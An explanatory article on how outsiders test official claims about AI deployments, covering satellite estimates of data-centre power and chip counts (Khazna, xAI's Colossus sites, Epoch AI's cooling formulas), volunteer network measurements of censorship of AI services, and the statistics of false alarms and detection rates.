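# Independent technical observation as a check on official claims about AI deployments

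## What outside observation can and cannot show

Independent technical observation means testing claims about AI systems without help from whoever makes the claims. Governments and companies announce how large their data centres are, which model answers a customer's request and what an app does with personal data. Outsiders can rarely inspect the facilities or systems directly, so researchers, journalists, regulators and competitors measure what they can access, such as satellite images of a data centre's roof or the replies a paid account receives.

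In April 2025, Khazna Data Centers, a company in the United Arab Emirates, reported progress on a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman. Its statement, reprinted in TradeArabia's *Khazna breaks ground on two data centre facilities in Abu Dhabi*, described the steel structures as "now complete". Satellite pictures could test this claim, because steel framing across a site of 100,000 square metres is visible from space.

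The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite pictures with the company's announcements. On 3 April, eighteen days before the statement, much of the building's eastern side was still bare ground, and builders had not finished the foundations there. Pictures from 28 May and 10 June show pale material, probably concrete slabs, on top of a dark base layer. Thin metal supports neared completion only around 22 August, when the eastern end was still bare slab. The Federation bases its conclusion mainly on the April picture, but the later ones are better evidence because they rule out the possibility that a fast crew caught up between 3 April and the statement.

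Every method of outside observation follows the same chain, which at Ajman looks like this:

1. Claim: the steel structures are complete.
2. Prediction: if that is true, any picture taken after 21 April will have steel standing over the whole footprint.
3. Proxy signal, meaning something measurable that stands in for what the observer cannot see: metal framing, as it appears from above.
4. Measurement, from a vantage point outside the claimant's control: dated satellite pictures, some of them free.
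5. Rival explanations: Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the Federation concedes.
6. Verdict: on the ordinary meaning of the words, the announcement came about four months early, or more.

The Federation also suggests that the press release was "optimistic or strategically timed", but that is a guess about motive, which pictures cannot test. Khazna's own dates do support the finding that work was behind schedule. In October 2024 the company promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, and the April statement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

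Ajman is an easy case because the proxy signal is almost the same as the thing claimed. Computing capacity is harder to check because the chips are indoors. Observers have to infer it from cooling fans and substations, and such indirect evidence has many possible explanations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, and may not even distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, except perhaps by their cooling.

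### Chips, data centres and models

Most large AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. One widely used model, Nvidia's H100, draws about 700 watts at full load. Newer chips are faster, so analysts express a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its performance.

A data centre houses thousands of these chips, along with their electricity supply and cooling. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is bulky and often stands outdoors, which makes it a useful proxy signal. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts a whole facility's power at about 1.3 times its IT power and compares the draw of a one-gigawatt site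 to that of a million American homes.

Developers use the chips to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. A large training run occupies many linked chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model means using it to answer requests, which customers usually send to an endpoint, an internet address where a provider answers with a named model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run a reference copy on their own hardware. A closed model's parameters stay with its developer and chosen partners, so outsiders have only the requests and replies as evidence.

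Official claims about AI deployments may concern how much computing there is, which model is deployed, or how a party behaves. Evidence of the amount of computing is physical and includes buildings, power lines, cooling and heat. As for which model is deployed, a provider might advertise one model and quietly answer some requests with a cheaper one, a practice called model substitution. An ordinary customer can look for this by sending chosen requests, called probes, and studying the replies, if possible against those of a reference copy of the advertised model. Claims about behavior include promises that an app sends data only where its privacy policy allows, or that a safeguard for children works. Evidence for these claims comes from network traffic, server logs and test accounts, and it has to cover a period of time because the promises are ongoing.

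### Looking without permission

An inspector inside the building could count the chips. On-site inspection is considered the gold standard in arms control, but it needs the consent of the inspected party, which is often missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms agreements during the Cold War. The agreements the two sides reached in the early 1970s relied on "national technical means": satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering.

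*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "national technical means" to AI. Five of its ten methods fall under that term because they need little or no access from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would build location tracking or usage reports into the chips themselves, which requires chip makers to cooperate. Whistleblowers belong in the first group, even though they work inside, because the accused party doesn't have to agree to them. By the same test, evaluators who work inside an AI company by arrangement with it are inspectors, however independent their judgement.

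Outside observation and on-site inspection work better together. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite pictures to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects a similar approach for AI, with aerial and infrared pictures used to identify suspect sites that inspectors then visit. Without a visit, suspicions about a site may remain unresolved.

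### Why refuting is easier than confirming

On 22 July 2024, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had switched on a training cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, with a single network connecting up to 100,000 H100 chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) reports calculations by Dylan Patel, head of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, on whether the site had enough power to run that many. The chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, and Patel estimated that the site would need around 155 with servers, networking and cooling included. The grid was supplying about 8 megawatts, and satellite pictures showed 14 mobile generators of 2.5 megawatts each, which add another 35. The total of 43 megawatts would run about 32,000 H100s, with some limits on their power.

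This is a one-sided physical bound, which limits what the site could have been doing but does not measure its actual activity. However the equipment inside is arranged, 43 megawatts cannot carry a 155-megawatt load, so an observer who has seen none of the chips can refute the claim that 100,000 were running at full load that week. The bound does not show that 32,000 were running. Nor does it show that the other 68,000 were missing, since chips can be installed without being powered, and Musk's "up to" described what the network could connect.

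Such a bound also depends on the observer finding every power source. Patel's first estimate counted only the 7-megawatt grid connection, enough for about 4,000 chips, so he thought the cluster could not run. When he noticed the generators, his upper bound rose eightfold.

It goes out of date, too. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a timeline of the Memphis site, estimates 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September, with 139 megawatts of IT power. The local utility's slides for a public meeting, MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), list 50 megawatts of grid capacity from August and a 150-megawatt substation only in 2025, so most of the electricity in that September estimate would have had to come from generators on site. Epoch AI's figures draw partly on company disclosures, which makes them a weaker check on the company than Patel's sum was. (Analysts later applied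 the same kind of reasoning to xAI's next site, Colossus 2, where Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* set the claim of a gigawatt against 350 megawatts of cooling.)

Confirming a claim about size takes much more evidence. The observer must show that the chips are there, that they have electricity and, if the claim is about activity, that they are working. Satellite images mainly provide evidence of installed capacity, the most a facility could run, rather than how much it is running now. An analyst can count cooling towers but, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, cannot tell how fast their fans are turning. An estimate that agrees with a claim can also be weak evidence for it if the estimate's range is wide. The Federation reports that Epoch AI's method gives roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for the Memphis site, which is consistent with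 the published figure of 300 but would be equally consistent with 220 or 480.

The same is true of promises about conduct, which observation can disprove more easily than confirm. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35, which was enough to show a breach. In October 2025, when the permit was for 15 permanent turbines, a satellite picture showed 12, and the Federation concludes that the company was keeping to its limit. But the picture shows compliance only on the day it was taken, and the company has to comply every day.

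A promise never to do something is the hardest kind to confirm, even with a monitoring network built for the purpose, as the ban on nuclear tests shows. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs 307 certified monitoring facilities around the world. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. An American official gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) responded that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared, and it can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

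Eleven days later, in a second statement, Floyd (2026) added that the network had registered two very small seismic events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level. Nobody could say with confidence what caused them from those data alone. The treaty provides further checks for such disputes, but only once it enters into force, which still requires nine more ratifications. The earlier report of no detection, like any such report, meant only that the network had detected nothing above its threshold. No instrument comparable to a seismograph can check an AI company's promise never to train on customers' files, and a breach could take place entirely on the company's own machines.

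### How far a result should move an observer

Physical bounds give unusually clear-cut results. Most tests of AI claims are statistical and sometimes give the wrong answer. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags a party whose claim is true, and its detection rate is how often it flags a party whose claim is false. The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which measures how strongly the flag counts against the claim.

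Lie detectors make a good worked example. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, speaking for a committee of the US National Academies, imagined an agency that tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The examiners can set the test to be sensitive or strict:

| Setting | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
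| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | about 1,600 of 9,990 | 80% | 16% | 5 |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | about 40 of 9,990 | 20% | 0.4% | 50 |

Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. The odds that a random employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A flag on the sensitive setting raises them to about 1 to 200, so nearly everyone flagged is innocent. A flag on the strict setting is much stronger evidence, raising the odds to about 1 to 20, but that setting misses eight of the ten spies.

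The starting odds matter as much as the test. The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), also considers 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, so the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1. The same two ratios raise those odds to 5 to 1 and 50 to 1, which means that between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail are guilty. An observer who screens hundreds of endpoints, most of which match their providers' claims, starts with low odds like the agency's, while one who tests a single provider after a string of specific complaints starts with odds closer to those for the criminal suspects.

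A pass also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of false claims that pass divided by the share of true claims that pass. On the sensitive setting, the ratio is 20 percent over 84 percent, or about 0.24, so a pass cuts the odds of spying to roughly a quarter of what they were. On the strict setting, it is 80 percent over 99.6 percent, or about 0.8, so a pass lowers the odds by only about a fifth. An observer who sets a test strictly to avoid accusing honest companies therefore gets flags worth acting on, but passes that barely confirm a company's claim.

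Fienberg's example assumes that no spy tries to beat the test, but companies and governments may well try. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each outside method, including burying a data centre, pumping its heat into a large body of water, and placing it inside a power plant so that its consumption does not stand out. A detection rate measured on parties unaware of the test will be too high for a party that knows how the test works.

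## Network probes and volunteers: testing what governments and internet providers say

Equipment inside a country's networks partly determines whether people there can open ChatGPT or Telegram. A government may announce a block without naming the networks it covers, or deny one that its citizens are complaining about. A researcher abroad learns little about either claim by opening the site at home, because that request never passes through the country's equipment. Testing these claims requires a connection to the affected network, which volunteers can provide by running a test on their own phones or laptops.

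Since 2012, the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) has offered free software for testing what governments and internet providers say. According to the OONI guide *Interpreting OONI data*, people in 241 countries and territories have contributed more than a billion measurements from 25,000 networks. OONI publishes the results almost immediately, so anyone can check a finding against the raw data.

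### How an OONI web test works

Opening a web page takes several steps, and a censor can interfere with any of them. OONI's software performs the steps from two places, the volunteer's device and a control server on an uncensored network, and compares the results.

1. Name lookup: The device asks a resolver, a server that works like an address book, for the numerical address of a site such as chatgpt.com. A censor can make the resolver return a false address or none at all.
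2. Connection: The device tries to connect to that address. If the volunteer's attempt fails and the control's succeeds, the provider may be blocking the address.
3. Encryption handshake: The device and the site set up encryption under a protocol called TLS. The device usually sends the site's name in readable form at this point, so filtering equipment can recognise it and cut the connection.
4. Page content: The device requests the page, and the software compares the reply with the one the control received. A different page may be a notice that the provider has blocked the site.

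If the results differ, OONI records an anomaly. It labels a site "confirmed blocked" only when it finds a known fingerprint, which is a block page or address that censors are known to return. Most real blocking appears in the data only as anomalies, because a connection broken by a censor looks much like one broken by a fault.

Faults unrelated to blocking are common. The volunteer's Wi-Fi may drop out, or a site may serve different pages in different countries. The control measurement helps identify a site that is down everywhere, but not a problem on the volunteer's side. OONI therefore advises looking for repeated failures of the same kind on the same network. Its newer analysis, described in its *User guide*, scores each layer of the connection separately as blocked, down or ok.

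Even a confirmed block can be misleading. One test run in Australia marked the BBC as blocked because the volunteer's device was using a Russian resolver. Voidly (2026), a company that makes a VPN and republishes OONI data, found 21 "confirmed" blocks of Facebook among 5,755 tests in the Netherlands, where there is no national block. The false-alarm rate was only 0.36 percent, but the errors occurred on three Dutch networks. Voidly's map lists a country once three networks each show at least one confirmation, so it wrongly included the Netherlands. This rule is more likely to produce such errors when people test a site more often. Voidly documented the error but kept the rule because a stricter one could miss countries where only a few providers block a site.

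Someone could also fake the results, since anyone can submit them. OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials* describes the anonymous credentials that the group was putting into production in July 2026 to counter this. According to OONI's *Year in Review*, the credentials let a device prove, for example, that it has been contributing for a long time, without revealing who owns it. This makes a sudden surge of false reports easier to discount, though a patient government could still run its own devices for months.

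### Volunteers, fixed devices and remote scans

Volunteers take a risk because the test contacts banned sites from their own connections, and their providers may keep a record of it. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024), a study of how European networks enforced those sanctions, notes that an informed-consent procedure explains the dangers to OONI's volunteers. Consent doesn't reduce the risk, and some governments are openly hostile to the project. In September 2024 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered the blocking of a page on OONI's data site because it contained information about getting around censorship.

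Other measurement systems avoid some of these problems and have different blind spots:

| System | Where the test runs | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OONI | Volunteers' phones and computers | Failures at any step of opening a page | Networks and dates with no volunteer |
| RIPE Atlas | Small devices that stay plugged in at homes, offices and data centres | Changes in name lookup, routes and connection times, on a regular schedule | What an ordinary web page contains |
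| Censored Planet | Researchers' machines, which send requests to servers in other countries | Blocking across many networks, without volunteers | Filters that act only on home customers |
| Wehe | An app that replays recorded traffic | Slowing aimed at a particular service | Slowing triggered by the service's own address |

RIPE Atlas belongs to the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. Its devices run continuously, so they can provide the baseline that volunteer data often lacks because people tend to start testing after something has gone wrong. The devices also time signals, which helps in locating machines. The sanctions study sent 12 name lookups per Russian media site through RIPE Atlas over three hours and used OONI's public results as further evidence.

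Remote scanning puts the fewest people at risk. In *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024), Berger and Shavitt queried more than 850,000 resolvers around the world, almost entirely from cloud servers in Europe and North America. About 0.5 percent of the queries went through home connections, none of them in China or Russia. But Berger and Shavitt acknowledge that a resolver may treat a foreign cloud server differently from a local customer.

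### Comcast and BitTorrent

In 2007 the American cable company Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, which lets users' computers send pieces of files directly to one another. Robb Topolski, a software tester in Oregon, noticed that his uploads kept failing and published his findings. That October, Associated Press reporters tried to transfer a copy of the King James Bible over Comcast connections. Two of three attempts failed, and the third started only after ten minutes.

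The failed downloads alone could have been bad luck, but the reporters also examined the traffic. Each computer had received a message, apparently from the other, telling it to end the connection, though neither had sent one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found the same thing by recording traffic at both ends. This was much better evidence of interference than any number of failed downloads, because a faulty network can lose messages but does not forge them.

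Comcast denied blocking any application, then said it was delaying some file-sharing traffic to manage congestion. In August 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled against the company, finding that the interference was not limited to times of congestion. A court overturned the order in 2010 because the commission lacked the authority to issue it, not because of a problem with the measurements of the interference.

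### Testing for deliberate slowing

Slowing a service is easier to deny than cutting it off, because congestion also slows networks every evening. Wehe, an app developed at Northeastern University, distinguishes deliberate slowing from congestion by replaying a recording of a service's traffic between the user's phone and a test server. It then replays the recording with the contents scrambled, so that equipment along the way cannot recognise the service. Congestion should affect both replays about equally. If the unscrambled replay is slower every time, some device is probably treating that service differently.

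*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes how researchers applied this method to Twitter in Russia. Eight vantage points in the country sent traffic with Twitter's name in the TLS handshake to a server in the United States, then sent it again with the bits flipped. Seven of the eight were throttled to around 130 to 150 kilobits per second, far too slow for video. Roskomnadzor had announced the slowdown in March 2021, so the test confirmed the main point of the official account.

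The researchers also narrowed down where the throttling equipment was. Every packet carries a counter that each router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. The researchers sent the forbidden name with lower and lower starting values until it no longer set off the throttling, which meant the packet was being discarded before it reached the equipment.

When YouTube slowed down in Russia in the summer of 2024, officials blamed Google's equipment. Google keeps servers inside other companies' networks to store popular videos close to viewers, and the state-controlled provider Rostelecom said that those in Russia were failing for lack of maintenance. Google denied that technical problems or its own actions were responsible. The official account was also inconsistent. On 25 July Alexander Khinshtein, who chaired the information-policy committee of Russia's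 lower house, described the slowdown as a deliberate measure against YouTube's management and said that desktop speeds would fall by up to 40 percent that week and 70 percent the next.

Many viewers found that a VPN restored normal speed. This is weak evidence of filtering, because a VPN that exits abroad bypasses Google's servers in Russia as well as any Russian filter. A test that circulated among Russian network engineers provided much stronger evidence. It requested a large file from a Russian hosting company's server, first under the server's own name and then with the name of a YouTube video server in the handshake. The download slowed sharply under the YouTube name. Google's equipment may also have been deteriorating, but it could not have caused this slowdown, because the download did not use it.

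According to the Wikipedia article *Blocking of YouTube in Russia*, Russian law has required providers since 2019 to install TSPU, filtering equipment that the state can manage centrally. Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) reports that a centre of the regulator, Roskomnadzor, now tests providers' networks and writes up those where a blocked site, typically YouTube, is reachable without passing through TSPU. Every recorded verdict ended in a fine. The regulator's critics use much the same kind of probe to detect blocking.

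Some governments admit to slowing services after outsiders detect it. Turkey Blocks, a monitoring project founded in 2015, detected restrictions on Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp in November 2016, after police detained opposition politicians. The prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, acknowledged that the government sometimes took such measures temporarily for security reasons. The project grew into NetBlocks, which reports disruptions worldwide.

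### Subsidised broadband in the United States

Claims about internet access can also concern whether a service exists at all. The Connect America Fund pays American companies to bring broadband to underserved, mostly rural addresses, and its oversight relies heavily on the companies' own reports. *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access Inequities* (Narechania, 2024) checked these reports against the companies' public websites. Software entered 537,000 residential addresses in 15 states into the websites and recorded which broadband plans, if any, the provider offered at each address.

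Companies had certified all of these addresses as served, but the audit found that only 55.45 percent were. Compliance with the FCC's minimum download speed of 10 megabits per second was 33.03 percent.

The design is clever because it compares two statements by the same company, which has a commercial reason to get the second one right. It does not measure anyone's connection, however. A website may turn away an address that the company could serve, making the audit too harsh, or advertise a speed that the line does not deliver, making it too lenient. Neither error seems likely to account for a gap of nearly half, though visiting or calling a sample of the addresses would test this better than the websites can.

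### A government telling the truth

On 16 November 2026, Iraq and Jordan each announced a block on Telegram. *OONI measurements of the Telegram blocks in Iraq and Jordan* (2026), by the anoni.net community, compares the announcements with volunteers' tests. Results in both countries turned anomalous between 15 and 16 November, Universal Time, and were all still anomalous on 20 November. Both countries are three hours ahead of Universal Time, so it was already 16 November there during the last three hours of the 15th.

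OONI's Telegram test cannot produce a "confirmed blocked" result, because only its website test looks for the necessary fingerprints. On their own, the measurements would show only that Telegram had stopped working in two countries at about the same time. The announcements explain who blocked it and why. The measurements show that the orders took effect on the networks the volunteers were using, but not that every provider complied.

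### Which AI services people can reach

In March and April 2024, Berger and Shavitt scanned 61 web addresses of AI services and concluded that China was blocking 14 of them. For ChatGPT, 97 percent of answers from nearly 125,000 Chinese resolvers were wrong, often pointing to addresses belonging to Facebook, Twitter or Dropbox. In Hong Kong and Macao, at most 0.3 percent of resolvers blocked ChatGPT. The filter stopped ChatGPT but not Claude or Google's Bard, which seemed oddly selective.

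Part of that selectivity came from the method, which tested only name lookup. OONI's data for the same period also showed that lookups for Bard in China worked normally, but that connections to it then failed. Berger and Shavitt report this, although elsewhere they describe Bard as not censored at all. A scan of one step can show that a country is blocking a service, but a normal result doesn't rule out blocking at another step.

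Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) reanalysed OONI web tests from 12 to 25 April 2026. In China, all 12 to 14 tests of each ChatGPT and Gemini address failed, while all 14 tests of Claude succeeded. These small samples are stronger evidence that ChatGPT and Gemini were consistently failing than that Claude was consistently working. If stray, independent faults spoiled one test in ten, the chance of 12 failures in a row would be one in a trillion. But if a tenth of Claude tests in China were failing, 14 successes in a row would still happen 23 percent of the time.

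People who can reach a site may also be unable to use it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and a network test cannot detect a refusal that comes after the page loads. The Chinese authorities publish no list of the sites they block, so there was no official statement to check against these results.

Elsewhere, Voidly's labels are hard to trust. The report finds "interference" with all five AI addresses it tested in Russia, at rates between 3.8 and 8.1 percent, but it applies the same label to the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada. Some of those anomalies may come from the sites' own defences against automated visitors. Without a comparison with the usual failure rate in an uncensored country, the Russian figures are weak evidence of interference. In June 2026 Voidly recorded a "critical" block of ChatGPT in Italy based on a single anomalous test. By late November it had paused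 its live checks of ChatGPT in Russia while it reviewed the source.

A more serious incident began in Russia on 6 September 2026. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) reported complaints from 27 regions. Staff at Comss, a Russian technology site, tried chatgpt.com from five connection points in Russia. Every attempt failed during the TLS handshake, while openai.com still worked. Antipov's *В России появились новые проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT* (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no global outage and that Roskomnadzor had not announced a block. Access returned after a few hours, according to BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026).

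Five identical failures make a random fault unlikely, and their position in the handshake fits a filter that reads the site's name. This evidence does not prove that the state was responsible. OpenAI does not support access from Russia, and if its server rejected Russian visitors early enough, the failures could look similar to a customer. The packet-counter method from the Twitter study might have shown whether the connections were breaking inside Russia. Antipov wrote at the time that nobody had published reproducible measurements, so calling it a proven block was premature.

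In Italy, the opposite happened: the authorities announced a block, but people could still use the service. On 30 January 2025 the country's data protection authority said that it had blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, later reported that the website and already installed copies of the app still worked. The authority had written to an association of internet providers, but it had no legal power to make them block anything, and they didn't. Its formal order restricted the processing of Italians' data, not access to the service. A probe on an Italian connection could show that the website was still reachable, contrary to the headline, but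 not whether DeepSeek was obeying the order.

The Russian regulator Roskomnadzor has denied restricting DeepSeek. On 22 July 2026, RT's *В РКН заявили, что не ограничивали доступ к DeepSeek* (2026) quoted it as saying that it had received no decision from an authorised body to restrict access. Users had complained of widespread failures on 24 May, but an overloaded service could explain these as easily as a filter. Volunteer data are a poor check on the denial because few volunteers test the site. Voidly found fewer than ten OONI results for DeepSeek's chat address across all countries in its 13-day window that April. None of the 25 short reports on new blocks that OONI published in 2025 concerned an AI service.

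## Satellite images: estimating how much computing a data centre holds

Network probes can show which AI services people can reach, but not how much hardware runs them. Much of that hardware is in data centres that are visible in satellite images, and the owners advertise the centres' size in megawatts or numbers of chips. Analysts test these figures by counting the equipment outside a building and calculating how much computing it could support. Epoch AI publishes its formulas along with its estimates for individual sites, so others can check the arithmetic.

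### Finding a site and recognising it

Analysts generally learn of a data centre from other sources before they look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases as the usual starting points, and some of these give only a rough location. For example, The New York Times alerted the group to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Once the analysts knew the county, they searched images of it until they found a large area of newly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

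From above, data centres and warehouses both look like large buildings with flat roofs. If only trucks and loading areas are visible around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A data centre should have cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which receives high-voltage electricity from the grid. The image resolution needed depends on the feature. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, each pixel covers a square of ground 50 centimetres across.

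| Feature | How it looks from above | Resolution needed | Common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new buildings | Bare earth, then foundations and a roof | 10 metres | Many kinds of building look the same at this stage |
| Substation | A grey slab with boxes, steel frames and cables | 50 centimetres | It may be indoors, as is common in China, or may serve a neighbour |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain rectangular boxes beside the building, without fans | 50 centimetres | They may cover only part of the site's full load |
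| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans on top | 50 centimetres | Other cooling machines with large fans look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans on top | 30 centimetres or finer | Some data centres keep their cooling equipment indoors |

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent pictures at ten-metre resolution, so anyone can work out roughly when builders cleared a site or put on a roof. Counting fans requires high-resolution pictures, which usually cost money. The Federation puts the price of a recent one at hundreds to several thousand dollars, although Google Earth offers some older ones free.

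When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the missing computing is in data centres below 100 megawatts, which attract little attention individually but could add up to a significant amount. The database also covers the United States more fully than other countries, as many local governments there put permits online.

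### From cooling fans to chips

Manufacturers publish the capacity of their cooling products. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of them to estimate how capacity depends on features that a satellite can pick up, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It has one model for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water. The estimate for each unit then goes into two formulas:

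IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, and peak PUE is that ratio at full capacity. By default, the group uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

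One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the cooling model can work. A satellite picture shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states the capacity in another form, as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, and one cooling-tower ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

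144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two results differ by only 0.6 percent. But both describe how much heat the towers could remove, which may be more than the chips inside produce.

Estimating the number of chips takes another formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. When analysts know the number of chips, they can reverse the calculation to get IT power. Epoch AI trusts that result more than an estimate from cooling, but it seldom has the information it needs.

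The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the top speed of an H100 on 8-bit numbers, a format that Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use. Nvidia's data sheet lists a speed twice as high, but that speed requires a shortcut called sparsity, which those runs generally don't use.

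The type of chip is the weakest part of the calculation. If no document identifies the chip, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring and assumes that they enter service one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

A wrong guess about the generation of chips can matter more than an error in the power estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. An analyst who knew the site's power exactly but picked the wrong generation of chips could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of two or more.

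### How large the errors are

In two cases, Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates almost exactly matched it. In others, it compared its estimates with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Those estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors. A fairer test would use sites that were not used in the adjustment.

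The group also estimates that any given figure for IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, that range is about 214 to 420 megawatts, and one estimate in five will miss by more than this factor. This is accurate enough to catch most companies that claim three times their real capacity, but a company that exaggerates by a fifth would probably go undetected.

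Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that the supposed cooling towers were air-cooled condensers. A similar mix-up that inflated an estimate by 50 percent could easily go unnoticed.

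Air-quality permits provide a useful check on estimates from satellite images. Data centres normally need these permits for their diesel backup generators, and the permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup for the site's peak load, so the total capacity can indicate the site's size. At the largest AI data centres, though, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak load. Permits also describe plans, which may change after filing, whereas satellite images show equipment that is already on site.

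For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Such agreement is reassuring as long as the sources are independent, since documents that all repeat a developer's press release would agree even more closely.

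Substations can also help in estimating a site's power supply. At xAI's first Memphis site, the Federation of American Scientists noticed that a third substation was about the same size as one the local utility had listed at 150 megawatts, and inferred that it could supply about as much. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts and that a new substation was being built to provide it. The existing substation was delivering 142 megawatts.

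### Colossus 2 and the gigawatt claim

In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for its second large data centre, Colossus 2. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on 22 August and estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a timeline of the site, counts 121 chillers on 8 September and gives the same cooling estimate.

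In January 2026 Elon Musk announced the launch of Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI. Tom's Hardware dates the announcement to 19 January, but that is the date of Epoch AI's reply on X. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* had reported the announcement on 18 January. According to Komersant, Musk also said that the site would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April.

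Epoch AI replied, according to Tom's Hardware, that Colossus 2 had too little cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200) at full power, even in winter. Its cooling capacity was only about 350 megawatts.

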